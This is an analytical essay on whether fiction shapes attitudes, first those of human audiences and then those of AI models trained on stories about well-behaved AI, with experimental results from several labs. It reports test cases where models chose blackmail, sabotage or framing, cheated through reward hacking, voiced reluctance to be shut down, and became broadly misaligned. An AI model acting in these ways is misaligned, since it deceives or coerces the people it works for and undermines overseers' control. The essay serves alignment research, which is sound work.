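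How long the effect lasts may depend on what the story changed. People can easily remember what a robot can do, but later news reports can displace a feeling about robots, as ordinary life could displace the dread that *The Day After* produced. The evidence covers much less than ten years, so a sponsor can't use it to judge whether a story would make people accept a power station a decade from now.

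### When the audience notices

If stories work by preventing counter-arguing, they should work less well on people who notice that someone is trying to persuade them. *Moving Pictures?*, a laboratory study of popular films, cites public opinion research in which persuasion was most likely when people did not realise that a message was political. The Levy family, who called *The Day After* propaganda and kept their opinion, fit this prediction.

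The combined experiments don't show the pattern clearly, however. Rahmani and colleagues compared stories made to persuade with stories made mainly to entertain and found nearly the same average effects, 0.233 and 0.241 standard deviations respectively. This might encourage sponsors, and the comparison may even understate the effect of the stories made to persuade, because researchers more often tested those in the field, where effects are smaller. But those stories were mostly about health, while the entertainment was mostly about prejudice, so the averages could be similar by coincidence.

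It also matters whether the audience has any reason to object. Most people don't mind a soap opera that encourages vaccination, but they might well object to one about the safety of a nuclear plant if the plant's owner had paid for it. An experimenter could test this by showing everyone the same film and telling only half of them who sponsored it.

### Who took part, and in what

About three-quarters of the papers that Rahmani and colleagues combined came from the United States, and more than half of the studies measured people only once, right after the story. There is less evidence on technology. The students who watched *Robot and Frank* were 21 on average and answered questions about care in old age. Their answers are weak evidence of how people who will need that care soon would respond, since those people may feel more strongly about it and have more to lose.

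The researchers also chose which stories to test. Appel and colleagues picked *Robot and Frank* partly because its robot resembles real designs and the film centres on a friendship, and they accept that a film about a dangerous invention might have had the opposite effect. Experiments can no longer show how the sponsors' own films and comics affected their original audiences, because a modern student's reaction to Disney's genie would be poor evidence of how a family reacted in 1957.

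Experiments also measure the effect of one more story on people who already know hundreds. The control group in a robot study has usually seen *The Terminator* or heard about it. Asimov was complaining about the effect of a whole genre over many years. Researchers cannot test that in a randomized experiment, because they would need to find people who had never encountered robots in fiction and assign half of them to grow up with stories about friendly ones.

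## Projects that write fiction for AI training data

Unlike researchers who study human readers, developers can choose all the text a language model learns from. Since 2025, a few groups have produced stories about trustworthy machines, or other trustworthy beings, to use as training data. Language models wrote nearly all of these stories.

### How a story could affect a model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, which they call personas. A model that predicts the next words of a novel needs some representation of what the characters want. In one of their examples, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A base model continued the story by having David give her a lukewarm reference.

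The developer gives the model a conversation between a user and an AI assistant, and the model predicts the assistant's next reply, as it would for any other character. The training data contains many AI characters, and some of the most famous, such as the Terminator and HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kill people. If the model bases the assistant partly on these characters, the assistant may behave treacherously in situations that resemble their stories. Adding stories about AIs that behave well might then change how the model portrays the assistant.

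Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), named the danger in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He told Transformer that many kinds of misbehaviour in AI systems look suspiciously like ones that people had already described online. Those people may have predicted correctly, researchers may find only the misbehaviour they are looking for, or the descriptions may have helped to cause it. The resemblance alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

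Transformer also reports that during training, Claude 4 sometimes behaved like the deceptive AI in Anthropic's published research, probably because transcripts from that research had got into its training data. Those transcripts were not science fiction, so better novels would address only part of the problem.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, was more concerned with how little anyone had decided about the assistant. In 2021 Anthropic researchers got a base model to act as a rudimentary assistant by showing it 14 sample conversations. *Signifier flotation devices* (2025), a blog post that draws on nostalgebraist's essay, traces modern chatbots, including Elon Musk's Grok, back to that character. The character's description left out so much that models had to fill in the rest, partly from whatever people wrote about AI.

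In the discussion of *the void* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter compared this to writing dialogue for an alien. You might know about the alien's planet and how its species evolved, but not its favourite video game or why it talks to humans, so you make something up and build on it. nostalgebraist told another commenter that the essay was meant to identify a problem rather than solve it. Any essay about treacherous AI can also end up in training data, and nostalgebraist admitted to worrying a little that describing the problem would make it worse.

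Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, credit nostalgebraist and several earlier writers with the general idea and turn it into two claims: that pretraining produces a repertoire of personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. One of their examples comes from a test of Claude Opus 4 in which a tester started the model's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of" and the model continued with "making paperclips." An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI risk, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have rewarded that goal. The completion is good evidence that the model learned about paperclips from such writing in pretraining, but not that it had a secret goal, because the tester had already written that it did.

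In their model, fiction about AI is also only one influence among many. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It evidently took that detail from text about humans. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains, but they recommend generating stories about AIs that behave admirably and adding them in pretraining or midtraining.

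### The fiction already in training data

Popular training datasets have included large collections of novels since OpenAI's first GPT model. Engineers commonly believe that fiction is useful because its language covers many social situations, but few people have studied how it affects a model.

The share of this fiction that is about AI is even less certain. In his original proposal, Silverbook guessed that a training set has about a trillion words, including 10 billion words of science fiction and 1 billion words of fiction about AI. He guessed that the AI misbehaves in about 70% of the fiction about AI, which leaves 300 million words about AI behaving well. Doubling that amount would raise the well-behaved share of AI fiction from 30% to 46%. But all the fiction about AI would still be only about 0.13% of the training set, and he did not count news articles, research papers or forum arguments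 about AI.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), a project from Google DeepMind and Princeton University, compared fictional AIs' decisions with human judgement. The researchers had a language model list works in which an AI or robot makes an ethical or unethical decision, and it produced 824, including 95 scientific books. For each one, the model recalled the key moments, described what the AI did and suggested better and worse alternatives. People then judged 264 possible actions in 51 of these situations. The fictional AIs' own decisions agreed with human judgement only 21.2% of the time.

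That figure exaggerates how badly AI behaves in fiction as a whole, because the method picks out the moments when an AI makes a critical decision. An AI that behaves well but uneventfully throughout a book would hardly affect the result. The model also got some plots wrong. For example, it described Skynet, the military computer in *The Terminator*, as attacking humanity to preserve the planet, but Skynet attacks because it sees humans as a threat to itself. Such errors would be serious in a literary history, but they matter less here because it is the model's own version of the stories that could affect its behaviour.

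Sermanet and colleagues also tested a current model on the dilemmas, and its answers matched human judgement 79.4% of the time without special instructions. So a model that has learned these plots can still usually reject what the characters did, at least when it is choosing from a list.

Even friendly robots from older fiction may be the wrong examples for an AI assistant. Marks and colleagues would like an assistant to be comfortable with being switched off or modified, to manage without lasting memories and to cooperate with many copies of itself. They point out that these traits are rare in fiction. Asimov's Third Law, for example, is about self-protection.

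### Hyperstition's 5,000 novels

Aaron Silverbook named his project to publish AI-written fiction "Hyperstition". The word combines "hyper" and "superstition". In a dissertation on the term, Martel (2021) applies it to the social processes by which a fiction makes itself real.

*Here's an Idea for You* (2025) reprints an announcement by the blogger Scott Siskind that explains how the project was funded. Siskind, who runs a grant programme, had helped the AI Futures Project write a sceptical post about self-fulfilling misalignment. The post ended by joking that if the theory were true, a few thousand books about well-behaved AI would solve the whole problem. Silverbook and a cofounder offered to produce the books, and Siskind gave them $5,000 for computing. Silverbook acknowledged the plan's limits in his proposal, writing that any strategy that depends on the internet being nice "is already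 doomed". He added that he would probably pay for the books himself if nobody else did.

The first 500 novels were not good. Silverbook reported that plot threads disappeared, characters' names got mixed up and the phrase "the words hung between them" could turn up a dozen times in one book. His team had given the models many pages of writing advice, made them plan each plot before writing, fed them the team's own fiction as a guide to style and added editing passes for consistency. They also switched models partway through a book to use the strengths of each. He called the result "half-decent".

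Silverbook used existing plots for the full set of 5,000 novels, because models writing at this length failed to stop at the right point and lost track of unresolved parts of the story. Siskind's readers sent in about 200 plot ideas, but most lacked a clear beginning, middle and end. For roughly the first 2,000 novels, the team asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT to summarise popular books that were out of copyright. These summaries were often confused, so the other 3,000 plots came from WikiPlots, a collection of plot summaries from Wikipedia. The team added three random story conventions to each plot for variety. In one of the novels, Huckleberry Finn has an AI companion that stays helpful to the end.

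Borrowing plots also avoids Asimov's problem of needing robots that malfunction, because *Huckleberry Finn* already has enough trouble and the AI can just help. But the AI may never face a hard choice of its own. A model could learn from such a book that AIs are pleasant company without learning what an AI should do when its developer wants to shut it down.

It is unclear whether the quality of the prose matters. *Machining Friction*, a critical essay on the project, guesses that the novels are "mind-numbingly dull", but says their value for this purpose depends on whether they contain a pattern of good behaviour that a model can generalise. Silverbook was also unsure whether readability mattered, but kept trying to improve it. In 2026 he and the writer Gwern Branwen announced the "Hyperstition AI Unslop Contest" ("slop" is slang for careless machine-written text). The contest is listed in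 *‘fiction by AI’ tag*, a page on Gwern's website. Files in the *‘Unslop AI fiction contest’ directory* show that it had semifinalists by the end of April and finalists by early June. Silverbook's proposal had earlier named Gwern's story "Clippy" as an example of the fiction that might be teaching AI to betray people.

### Stories about beings that are not AI

With his second collection, Silverbook tried to avoid the influence of existing robot stories instead of outnumbering them. The idea, which he credits to Turner and another researcher, was to invent a kind of benevolent, angel-like being, train a model on stories about it, and begin every conversation by telling the model that it is one of these beings. If the model has never seen a story in which such a being betrays anyone, it has no bad examples to follow.

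The being needed a name with no associations. Silverbook first chose an obscure symbol, but a commenter pointed out that an online subculture called spiralists already used it often. Geodesic Research, the group that planned to test the stories, intended to add a new item to the model's vocabulary. The published stories use a placeholder, so anyone can substitute a different name.

The team generated 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each, about 400 million words in total. By Silverbook's own guess, that is more than all existing fiction about well-behaved AI. The settings range from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression, and the forms include folk tales, journals and novels written as letters. The being may be the hero, an adviser, a village elder or a member of the household. Each story also illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude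 should behave.

Some principles were difficult to turn into stories. A plot about opposing racism seemed to need a very racist villain, and one about preventing the end of the world needed somebody trying to end it. The team only sometimes found ways around this. A model that learns to imitate characters would also learn about these villains, although they are at least not the character it is meant to be.

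Geodesic's first test gave mildly positive results, but Silverbook became more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to give an AI its character. He suspects that the stories are too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough to train a model well. He also accepts that falsely telling a model it is an angel could cause a lot of confusion in a real product.

### Anthropic's own stories

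Anthropic could use its own stories to train Claude without asking anyone else. Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude sometimes chose blackmail in the company's tests. They concluded that its safety training had mostly covered ordinary chat, so in an unfamiliar situation Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. They think Claude most likely learned those expectations from science fiction.

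They produced their first stories by asking a model to write about an AI acting in line with the constitution. A later set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, focused on what they called good "mental health". The AI in these stories sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, while the narration describes its thoughts. Many of the plots are just awkward conversations with users, and none of the stories targets blackmail. The stories average about 2,500 tokens, which is much shorter than Silverbook's.

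The narration is the main reason for using fiction. A sample conversation can show an assistant refusing to do something, but a narrator can also explain what the assistant considered and why it refused. Training on the stories reduced misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests, though Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content was necessary or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

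By November 2026 the idea had reached people who think more about stories than about machine learning. *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) compares current practice to parents telling their toddlers about every bad decision in history, with an occasional uplifting tale. Anthropic used synthetic document fine-tuning to train on both stories and other documents, and compared the mixture with the other documents alone. Finn mistakenly contrasts the stories with the method itself, writing that they worked much better than synthetic document fine-tuning alone.

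### Stories on behalf of animals and digital minds

Sentient Futures, which works on behalf of animals and possible digital minds, runs a website with a research group called CaML. Anyone can type in an idea and get back a machine-written essay or short story about AI that protects non-humans, for example by monitoring water quality or listening for signs of distress in animals. The organisers offered $5,000 in prizes and plan to offer AI companies collections of the best pieces for midtraining.

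The site varies the structure, style, setting and species so the pieces aren't too alike, and removes common signs of machine writing. It then runs each piece through Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, and scores the piece by how strongly it activates patterns that the organisers associate with compassion. The score saves people from reading everything, but it is a questionable basis for a prize. A piece that keeps mentioning tenderness might beat one in which an AI has to weigh a farmer's livelihood against the welfare of their animals.

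Hyperstition and Anthropic mostly want AI to be trustworthy, which few people would oppose. Sentient Futures wants AI to hold a particular moral view that many people reject or have never considered. If an assistant refused to help design a fish farm, its developer might call that misalignment, while the story writers might call it success. The method would work equally well for a government or a church that wanted models to share its values, and such a project would look much more like the sponsored films of the 1950s.

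### Publishing on the web or supplying a dataset

A writer can put stories on the open web and hope that developers collect them, or can offer developers a finished dataset.

Publishing needs nobody's permission and could in principle reach every company that gathers text from the web, including those with no interest in the idea. But the author can't control what a developer does with the text, and the developer's software may discard thousands of similar machine-written novels as duplicates or junk. According to Transformer, a company could also filter out stories about AI villains or label stories as good or bad examples before training. A crude filter that removed everything about AI would also remove the friendly stories. The author would probably never find out what happened to the stories. People who want AIs to be treacherous could also publish their own fiction without permission.

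Siskind saw this difficulty from the start. According to the announcement quoted in *Aaron Silverbook*, a wiki page, he and Silverbook were "still working on how to get this included in training corpuses". Silverbook had proposed to flood the internet, but he released the 5,000 novels as a single compressed file on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. Researchers can easily find and use the novels there, but an automatic collector of web pages might well miss them. Silverbook says that unnamed people at AI laboratories have experimented with the novels, which is far short of a company using them to train a product.

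A developer who accepts a dataset of stories can choose when in training to use it, which greatly changes the stories' share of the training text. Half a billion tokens of stories would be 0.1% of the pretraining text that Tice and colleagues used for their small models, but 1% of their midtraining text. Anthropic's 30 million tokens would be only 0.006% of the same pretraining text. The developer can also train one model with the stories and another without them, and compare the two, whereas someone who only publishes on the web can neither run that comparison nor choose when the stories are used.

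With either route, the developer decides whether to use the stories. Tandy was in a similar position when it offered its Superman comics to schools, because teachers could choose not to use them. Sentient Futures will have to persuade companies that they want models to care about fish before its stories can affect the models.

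## Training experiments on language models

In 2026 several groups compared models trained with and without added stories or other documents. Their results bear on whether adding text about well-behaved AI makes a model behave better, and on whether models misbehave because of the text about treacherous AI already in their training data. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, because added text could reduce misbehavior that has some other cause.

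### Four versions of one model

Tice and colleagues, some of whom work at Geodesic Research, trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote their test questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety. For each of 2,671 questions, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation does the right thing, and about as many in which it does the wrong thing. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. These held-out questions test whether the documents also affect a model's answers about situations they don't cover.

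The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. A model that guessed at random would score 50%. For the last column, all four models had gone through the same post-training and were instructed to be a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant.

| Text about AI in training | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | Matching questions, after post-training |
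|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| About 1% bad-AI documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| About 1% good-AI documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good-AI documents had by far the largest effect. For the questions with matching documents, this training was a little like giving students thousands of worked answers before the exam. The fall from 40% to 6% on the held-out questions is more impressive, but the same model wrote both sets of questions from the same kind of literature, so the held-out questions were also fairly close to the documents.

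The effect survived post-training, though a model can score well on this test without special documents. OLMo 2, a model of about the same size from another group, scored 8% with the same instruction. It was much better at mathematics than the four models, so the comparison isn't fair.

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the good-AI documents only near the end of training. They trained a model on half a billion tokens of the documents in an extra stage after midtraining, which lowered its score to 1% before post-training. After post-training, and without any special instruction, it scored 15%, compared with 13% for the model that had received about ten times as many documents throughout its training. A developer could therefore train an existing model on the documents instead of starting again. However, adding the documents during midtraining alone left the final score at 24%, and this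 effect of timing is hard to explain.

The researchers trained each version only once. Their error bars come from presenting each question in eight ways, so they don't show how much the scores would vary if someone trained the same model again from a different random start. Each repeat would have cost roughly $35,000 in computing. This hardly matters for the good-AI documents, because the team added them to six versions of the model, with and without filtering and at three different stages, and all six scored between 1% and 9% before post-training. But a difference as small as the one between 45% and 51% could be due to chance.

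A bigger weakness is that the models only chose from a list of options, though models this small could not have managed a more realistic test. The documents also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four points. They did not protect the models against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ways.

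### When the added text was fiction

The documents in the main experiment were a mix of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries. The result supports adding text about good AI in general, but it does not show how much the fiction contributed.

An appendix to the paper comes closer to testing fiction alone. Tice and colleagues removed most mentions of AI from the training text, then added one of three collections during midtraining. The first was the good-AI documents from the main experiment. The other two came from Silverbook's Hyperstition project. One had 5,219 stories with a loyal AI companion (about 880 million tokens), and the other had 28,872 of the stories about benevolent beings (about 350 million tokens).

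Both collections of fiction did much worse than the mixed documents, and Tice and colleagues call their results for story-based training negative. The stories about benevolent beings helped somewhat when the researchers told the model that it was one of these beings, as it then chose fewer misaligned actions than the model trained on ordinary web text. But removing text about AI alone lowered the rate of misaligned actions from 45% to 31% in the main experiment, so the filtering may account for some of this improvement.

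Silverbook considers the results mildly positive but reports in *Special Persona Training* that the stories seem less effective than dense, repetitive text saying that the beings are always good and that the model is one of them. Silverbook thinks the obvious next experiment is to replace the role-model fiction with something more like CocoMelon, a very repetitive cartoon for toddlers. The account describes the comparison as tentative and gives no figures. Tice and colleagues still wanted to compare the stories with direct documents about the same beings, so the blunt text that did better may have been about ordinary AI systems, which would make the comparison harder to interpret.

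Tice and colleagues suggest several reasons why the fiction did badly. Many of a story's tokens go to scenery, plot and other characters. The mixed documents also resembled the test questions much more closely than the fiction did. And a small model may not be able to generalize from an AI that is a good companion to Huckleberry Finn to one that must decide whether to deceive its evaluators.

If the problem is that fiction is diluted, shorter stories or more of them might be enough. If the problem is the subject, a story about an AI that accepts being shut down should work about as well as an article about one. A fair test would present the same scenarios as stories and as articles of equal length. The comparison in the appendix varied both genre and subject, so it is better evidence against stories about cheerful AI companions than against fiction in general.

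### Anthropic's stories and conversations

Kutasov and colleagues got better results from fiction, using larger commercial models and a more realistic test. Their three "honeypot" scenarios gave a model a goal and a tempting but unethical way to reach it, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague for a crime.

Their simplest experiment trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution. None of the stories was about the honeypots. They then trained this model and a comparison model to hold conversations, using the same general transcripts for both. The model trained on stories misbehaved significantly less often. This is close to a test of fiction alone, because the two models differed only in the stories. However, the comparison model got no extra documents, so some of the benefit could have come from any extra text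 about AI.

Larger experiments mixed stories with other documents. Adding the roughly 12,000 stories about an AI with good "mental health" cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Training on a large collection of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, but that result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the stories.

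Anthropic also trained models on conversations, some of which worked very well with much less text. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on the three honeypots.

| Conversations added | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| The assistant behaves well in scenarios like the honeypots | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
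| The same, with more conversations | 85 million | about 1% |
| The assistant advises a user who has an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice conversations, the user rather than the AI faces the difficult choice. In one, an engineer who protects a power grid asks how much authority to give automated defences. Claude declines to recommend a number and suggests working through scenarios with the people responsible. Claude wrote each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

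The story experiments started from different models, which had higher rates of blackmail, so the table doesn't show how much better advice is than fiction. But it suggests that explaining the reasons for good behaviour produces much of the improvement. The "mental health" stories also explain reasons, through the narration. A story in which an AI behaves well for no stated reason may be much less effective, however friendly the AI is.

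Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the benefit lasts through reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model tries tasks and the developer rewards the better attempts. They further trained four versions of a smaller Claude model to avoid harmful behaviour. Three of the versions had already trained on documents about the constitution, and the benefit of those documents persisted. The experiment is only indirect evidence about stories, because it tested documents about the constitution. It was also an easy test, because the further training itself rewarded harmless behaviour.

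Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the blackmail tests. The company changed much else in its training at the same time, so that result is weak evidence of the stories' effect.

### A rerun at OpenAI

Two months before Anthropic published these results, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a less successful attempt. The researchers trained one model, about the size of OpenAI's commercial reasoning model o4-mini, on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good-AI documents, a second on the same number of bad-AI documents, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks through reinforcement learning, without any safety training.

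On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the model trained on good-AI documents did best and the one trained on bad-AI documents did worst. But the differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three models chose the aligned action much more often.

The differences mostly disappeared on tests that looked less like the documents. In most of the conversation tests, the good-AI and bad-AI models behaved about equally well, though the good-AI model did better on a blackmail scenario and the bad-AI model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. In other tests, the models had to act on their own, for example on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly.

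Oddly, both the good-AI model and the bad-AI model did at least as well on every conversation test as the model with no added documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making AI misbehaviour more prominent, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly. This could also explain part of the benefit Anthropic found from its 14 million tokens of stories. Another model trained on stories about badly behaved AI would have been a useful control.

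OpenAI trained only one model of each kind, on one kind of document, so this result does not settle whether the method works. The documents also show an AI making one decision at a time, while Anthropic's describe a whole character and its reasons. In June 2026, OpenAI reported a more encouraging result with a different method. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits directly in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some in areas that the training had not covered.

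### Stories about human characters

The clearest evidence that stories alone can change an assistant comes from stories without any AI in them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments on two full-sized models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, with several runs. The stories are 500 to 1,000 words long and have little plot. In most of them, one person asks another for help.

In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such stories. In 100 of them, the helper gives good advice until the other person becomes insulting, then switches to subtly harmful advice while staying friendly. The trained assistant gave rude users harmful advice in this way in 16% of conversations, and never did so with polite users. When trained without those 100 stories, it did so with rude users in about 1% of conversations. The test conversations covered subjects that the stories did not, such as medicine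 and home safety.

In another experiment, only the narration showed how characters felt about their work. In one set of stories, a character gives good help with spreadsheets but hesitates over the keys and seems to dislike the work. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose spreadsheet tasks over comforting someone 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories about characters who seemed to enjoy spreadsheets. This supports Anthropic's idea that narration can teach a model things that dialogue doesn't.

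The assistant also picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it. In one set of stories, helpful characters start talking about bees when told not to do something, while rude and unhelpful characters start talking about crows. The assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the unhelpful characters' habit in about 10%. This should be reassuring for Silverbook, whose stories needed some villains, because a villain who is nothing like an assistant may do less harm than a polite, knowledgeable adviser who turns on people when provoked.

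Whether the character is an AI seems to matter much less. In preliminary experiments, stories about AI characters did not have a significantly greater effect than stories about people. If that holds up, a writer who wants to influence AI models has no particular need to write about AI, and stories about helpful doctors and librarians already in the training data may influence models about as much as stories about good robots.

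These models were trained on large numbers of nearly identical stories, which they learned to produce when a user asked for a story. Real training data also contains a great deal of other text, and when the researchers mixed similar stories into text resembling ordinary pretraining data, the effect on a base model was much weaker. The experiments show that fiction can change an assistant's behaviour, but a few thousand stories on the web may be far too few to do it.

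### What happens in later training

Models in training sometimes learn to pass programming tests by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Learning to cheat can lead to emergent misalignment. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to prevent this with 56,000 machine-written documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws in their tests.

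At first the documents seemed to work. The 70-billion-parameter model described reward hacking favourably and kept doing so when challenged. Jose and Stastny then trained it on coding problems with faulty tests, which taught it to cheat. It became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without being trained on the documents. On a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the other models' five runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Telling the model during this training that cheating was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

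This experiment suggests that tests that only ask a model questions can mislead, because the model's answers did not predict how it would respond to later training. It did not test fiction or text about trustworthy AI. Jose and Stastny also found that documents could teach the model a new association between reward hacking and particular ethical opinions, and that this one did carry over. They think documents can add associations but do not easily replace existing ones. If a model already associates AI with betrayal, stories about loyal AI might not easily replace that association. Silverbook should avoid this problem because its beings are invented.

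Another possibility is that most of these projects add their text too late. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short comments into about 10% of pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant reflects on the document in the first person, in line with a written set of values. They compared models trained on the comments from the beginning with models given them only at the end of pretraining. They then tested the models on moral dilemmas that the comments did not cover. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, starting early reduced risky choices by about 4 percentage points more than starting late. In a model with 3 billion weights and five times as much training text, the difference was 19 points.

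This is hard to reconcile with Tice and colleagues' success in adding documents at the end, though the two studies used different kinds of text and different tests. It might partly explain OpenAI's disappointing result, because OpenAI also added its documents late. However, the comments are not stories, and even the larger of these models is small. The benefit on the dilemmas also appeared only when post-training used answers in a similar style, which a story writer cannot control.

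Geodesic has since worked with a much larger model, with 120 billion weights. Edward James Young describes midtraining it on documents saying that AIs can be misaligned in one specially marked mode and are otherwise aligned. The aim is to confine any bad behaviour the model learns in later training to that mode.

### Did stories about evil AI cause the blackmail?

Evidence that good documents help cannot by itself show that bad stories did the harm. Anthropic has nevertheless claimed publicly that they did. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company's view that the blackmail came primarily from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

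The best support for this comes from the model that Tice and colleagues trained without most text about AI. It chose the misaligned action in 31% of cases, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. On the held-out questions, the rates were 22% and 40%. But the filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining text, including general discussion of AI as well as fiction about characters such as HAL 9000, so the effect can't be attributed to science fiction alone. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to pick whichever option came first. Tice and colleagues presented every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. Some of the difference may come from this tendency.

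In their experiments, the effect of adding bad-AI documents depended on when in training they were added. Documents spread through the whole of training raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six points, and not at all on held-out questions. After post-training, that model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen it early. Documents added only near the end raised the rate much more, to between 67% and 74% before post-training, and it was still above 40% afterwards. Science fiction about evil robots is presumably scattered through the web text that models read in pretraining, which is more like the first case, where the model ended up better behaved.

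Simon Lermen, in *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, accepts that models learn behaviour from characters in their training data, but objects to the narrower claim that text about evil AI caused the blackmail. He offers two other explanations that fit Anthropic's results. The first is that the model drew on stories about people. The test included an employee's secret affair and a threat to replace the model, details that a story would normally use, and the model could have continued the plot as a disgruntled human employee would. The second is that reinforcement learning had given the model a weak tendency to seek power, and it could predict that blackmail would work. In either case, training on many positive stories could have suppressed the behaviour without addressing its cause.

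A commenter on Lermen's post replied that the stories are still useful evidence. They changed what the model had learned about AI from documents, and its behaviour changed too, even after ordinary post-training. That makes Anthropic's explanation plausible, but doesn't make it more likely than the explanation about human blackmailers, because stories about a principled AI would have weakened their influence too.

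The experiments in *Story Imprinting* make Lermen's first explanation more credible because they show assistants copying human characters who turn on someone after an insult. *Story Imprinting* also recalls an earlier study in which Grosse and colleagues estimated which training documents had most influenced an AI's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in the desert.

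Kutasov and colleagues rejected explanations like Lermen's second one, partly because their models' behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning. However, that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour and did not include coding or other tasks. The improvement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's safety training was not teaching blackmail, but much weaker evidence that training on those other tasks had not taught it.

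They also found that Claude misbehaved more in a research-sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a different name. This fits their view that the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when it isn't playing Claude. But the result doesn't show which pretraining material the model drew on. It could have been stories about dangerous AI, such as The Terminator, or stories about people, such as office thrillers.

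*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026) describes a search for the training documents most closely linked to a misaligned persona inside a model. Further training on those human-written documents did not make the model broadly misaligned, but training on machine-written questions and answers based on them did, with misaligned answers in up to about 10% of cases. The researchers think that pretraining had already formed the persona and that the questions and answers attached it to the assistant. If the blackmail arose in a similar way, bad text and later training would both have been necessary, and dividing the blame between them would be as arbitrary as dividing it between *The China Syndrome* and Three Mile Island.

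## Arguments for and against applying the human record to language models

The history of persuasive fiction seems to suggest that writing stories for AI models is a waste of effort. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Fiction intended to change people's attitudes to a technology has rarely changed them by a measurable amount.
2. Language models resemble human readers in the ways that decide whether a story has an effect.
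3. So fiction written for language models will have little effect on them.

The claim that fiction failed to change people's attitudes is weaker than it looks. Hardly any sponsor measured attitudes, so there is little evidence either way for Disney and IBM, and randomised experiments have found small average effects. But the argument that fiction will also fail with models depends most on the claim that models resemble readers. If they don't, stories for models might still fail, but the history of stories for people would be no reason to expect it.

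Anyone who uses this argument to dismiss stories about loyal AI should also doubt that frightening fiction such as *The Terminator* has made any model treacherous.

### How models differ from readers

Several differences between a language model and a film audience favour the project. Someone who thinks a film about reactors sounds dull can watch something else, but a model trains on whatever text the developer supplies, and every document helps adjust its weights. The model also has no obvious opportunity to argue back as the Levys did with *The Day After*, because pretraining rewards only accurate prediction, which an objection to the plot would not improve. The developer can repeat the same lesson in thousands of different stories and decide when in training the model gets them, which is far more control than any film sponsor had.

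Other differences between people and language models count against applying the human record. A model can get better at predicting stories about kind robots without behaving kindly itself, much as a novelist can write a convincing murderer. And if stories persuade people mainly by keeping them too absorbed to object, they may not have that advantage with a model. Plain statements might then work just as well and take up less text.

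People can also check a story against experience. A clerk who had seen *Desk Set* could watch what happened when a computer arrived at the office. A model in pretraining has only text, which makes a story harder to check, but that text includes records of how real AI systems have behaved. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a paper on training models to care about animals, predicts that evidence about current systems will outweigh older expectations if AI develops gradually. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *the void*, the pseudonymous writer janus similarly argued that the traces earlier models leave in training data influence later models more than any particular discussion of AI does. If so, transcripts of real assistants may affect a model more than novels about AI do.

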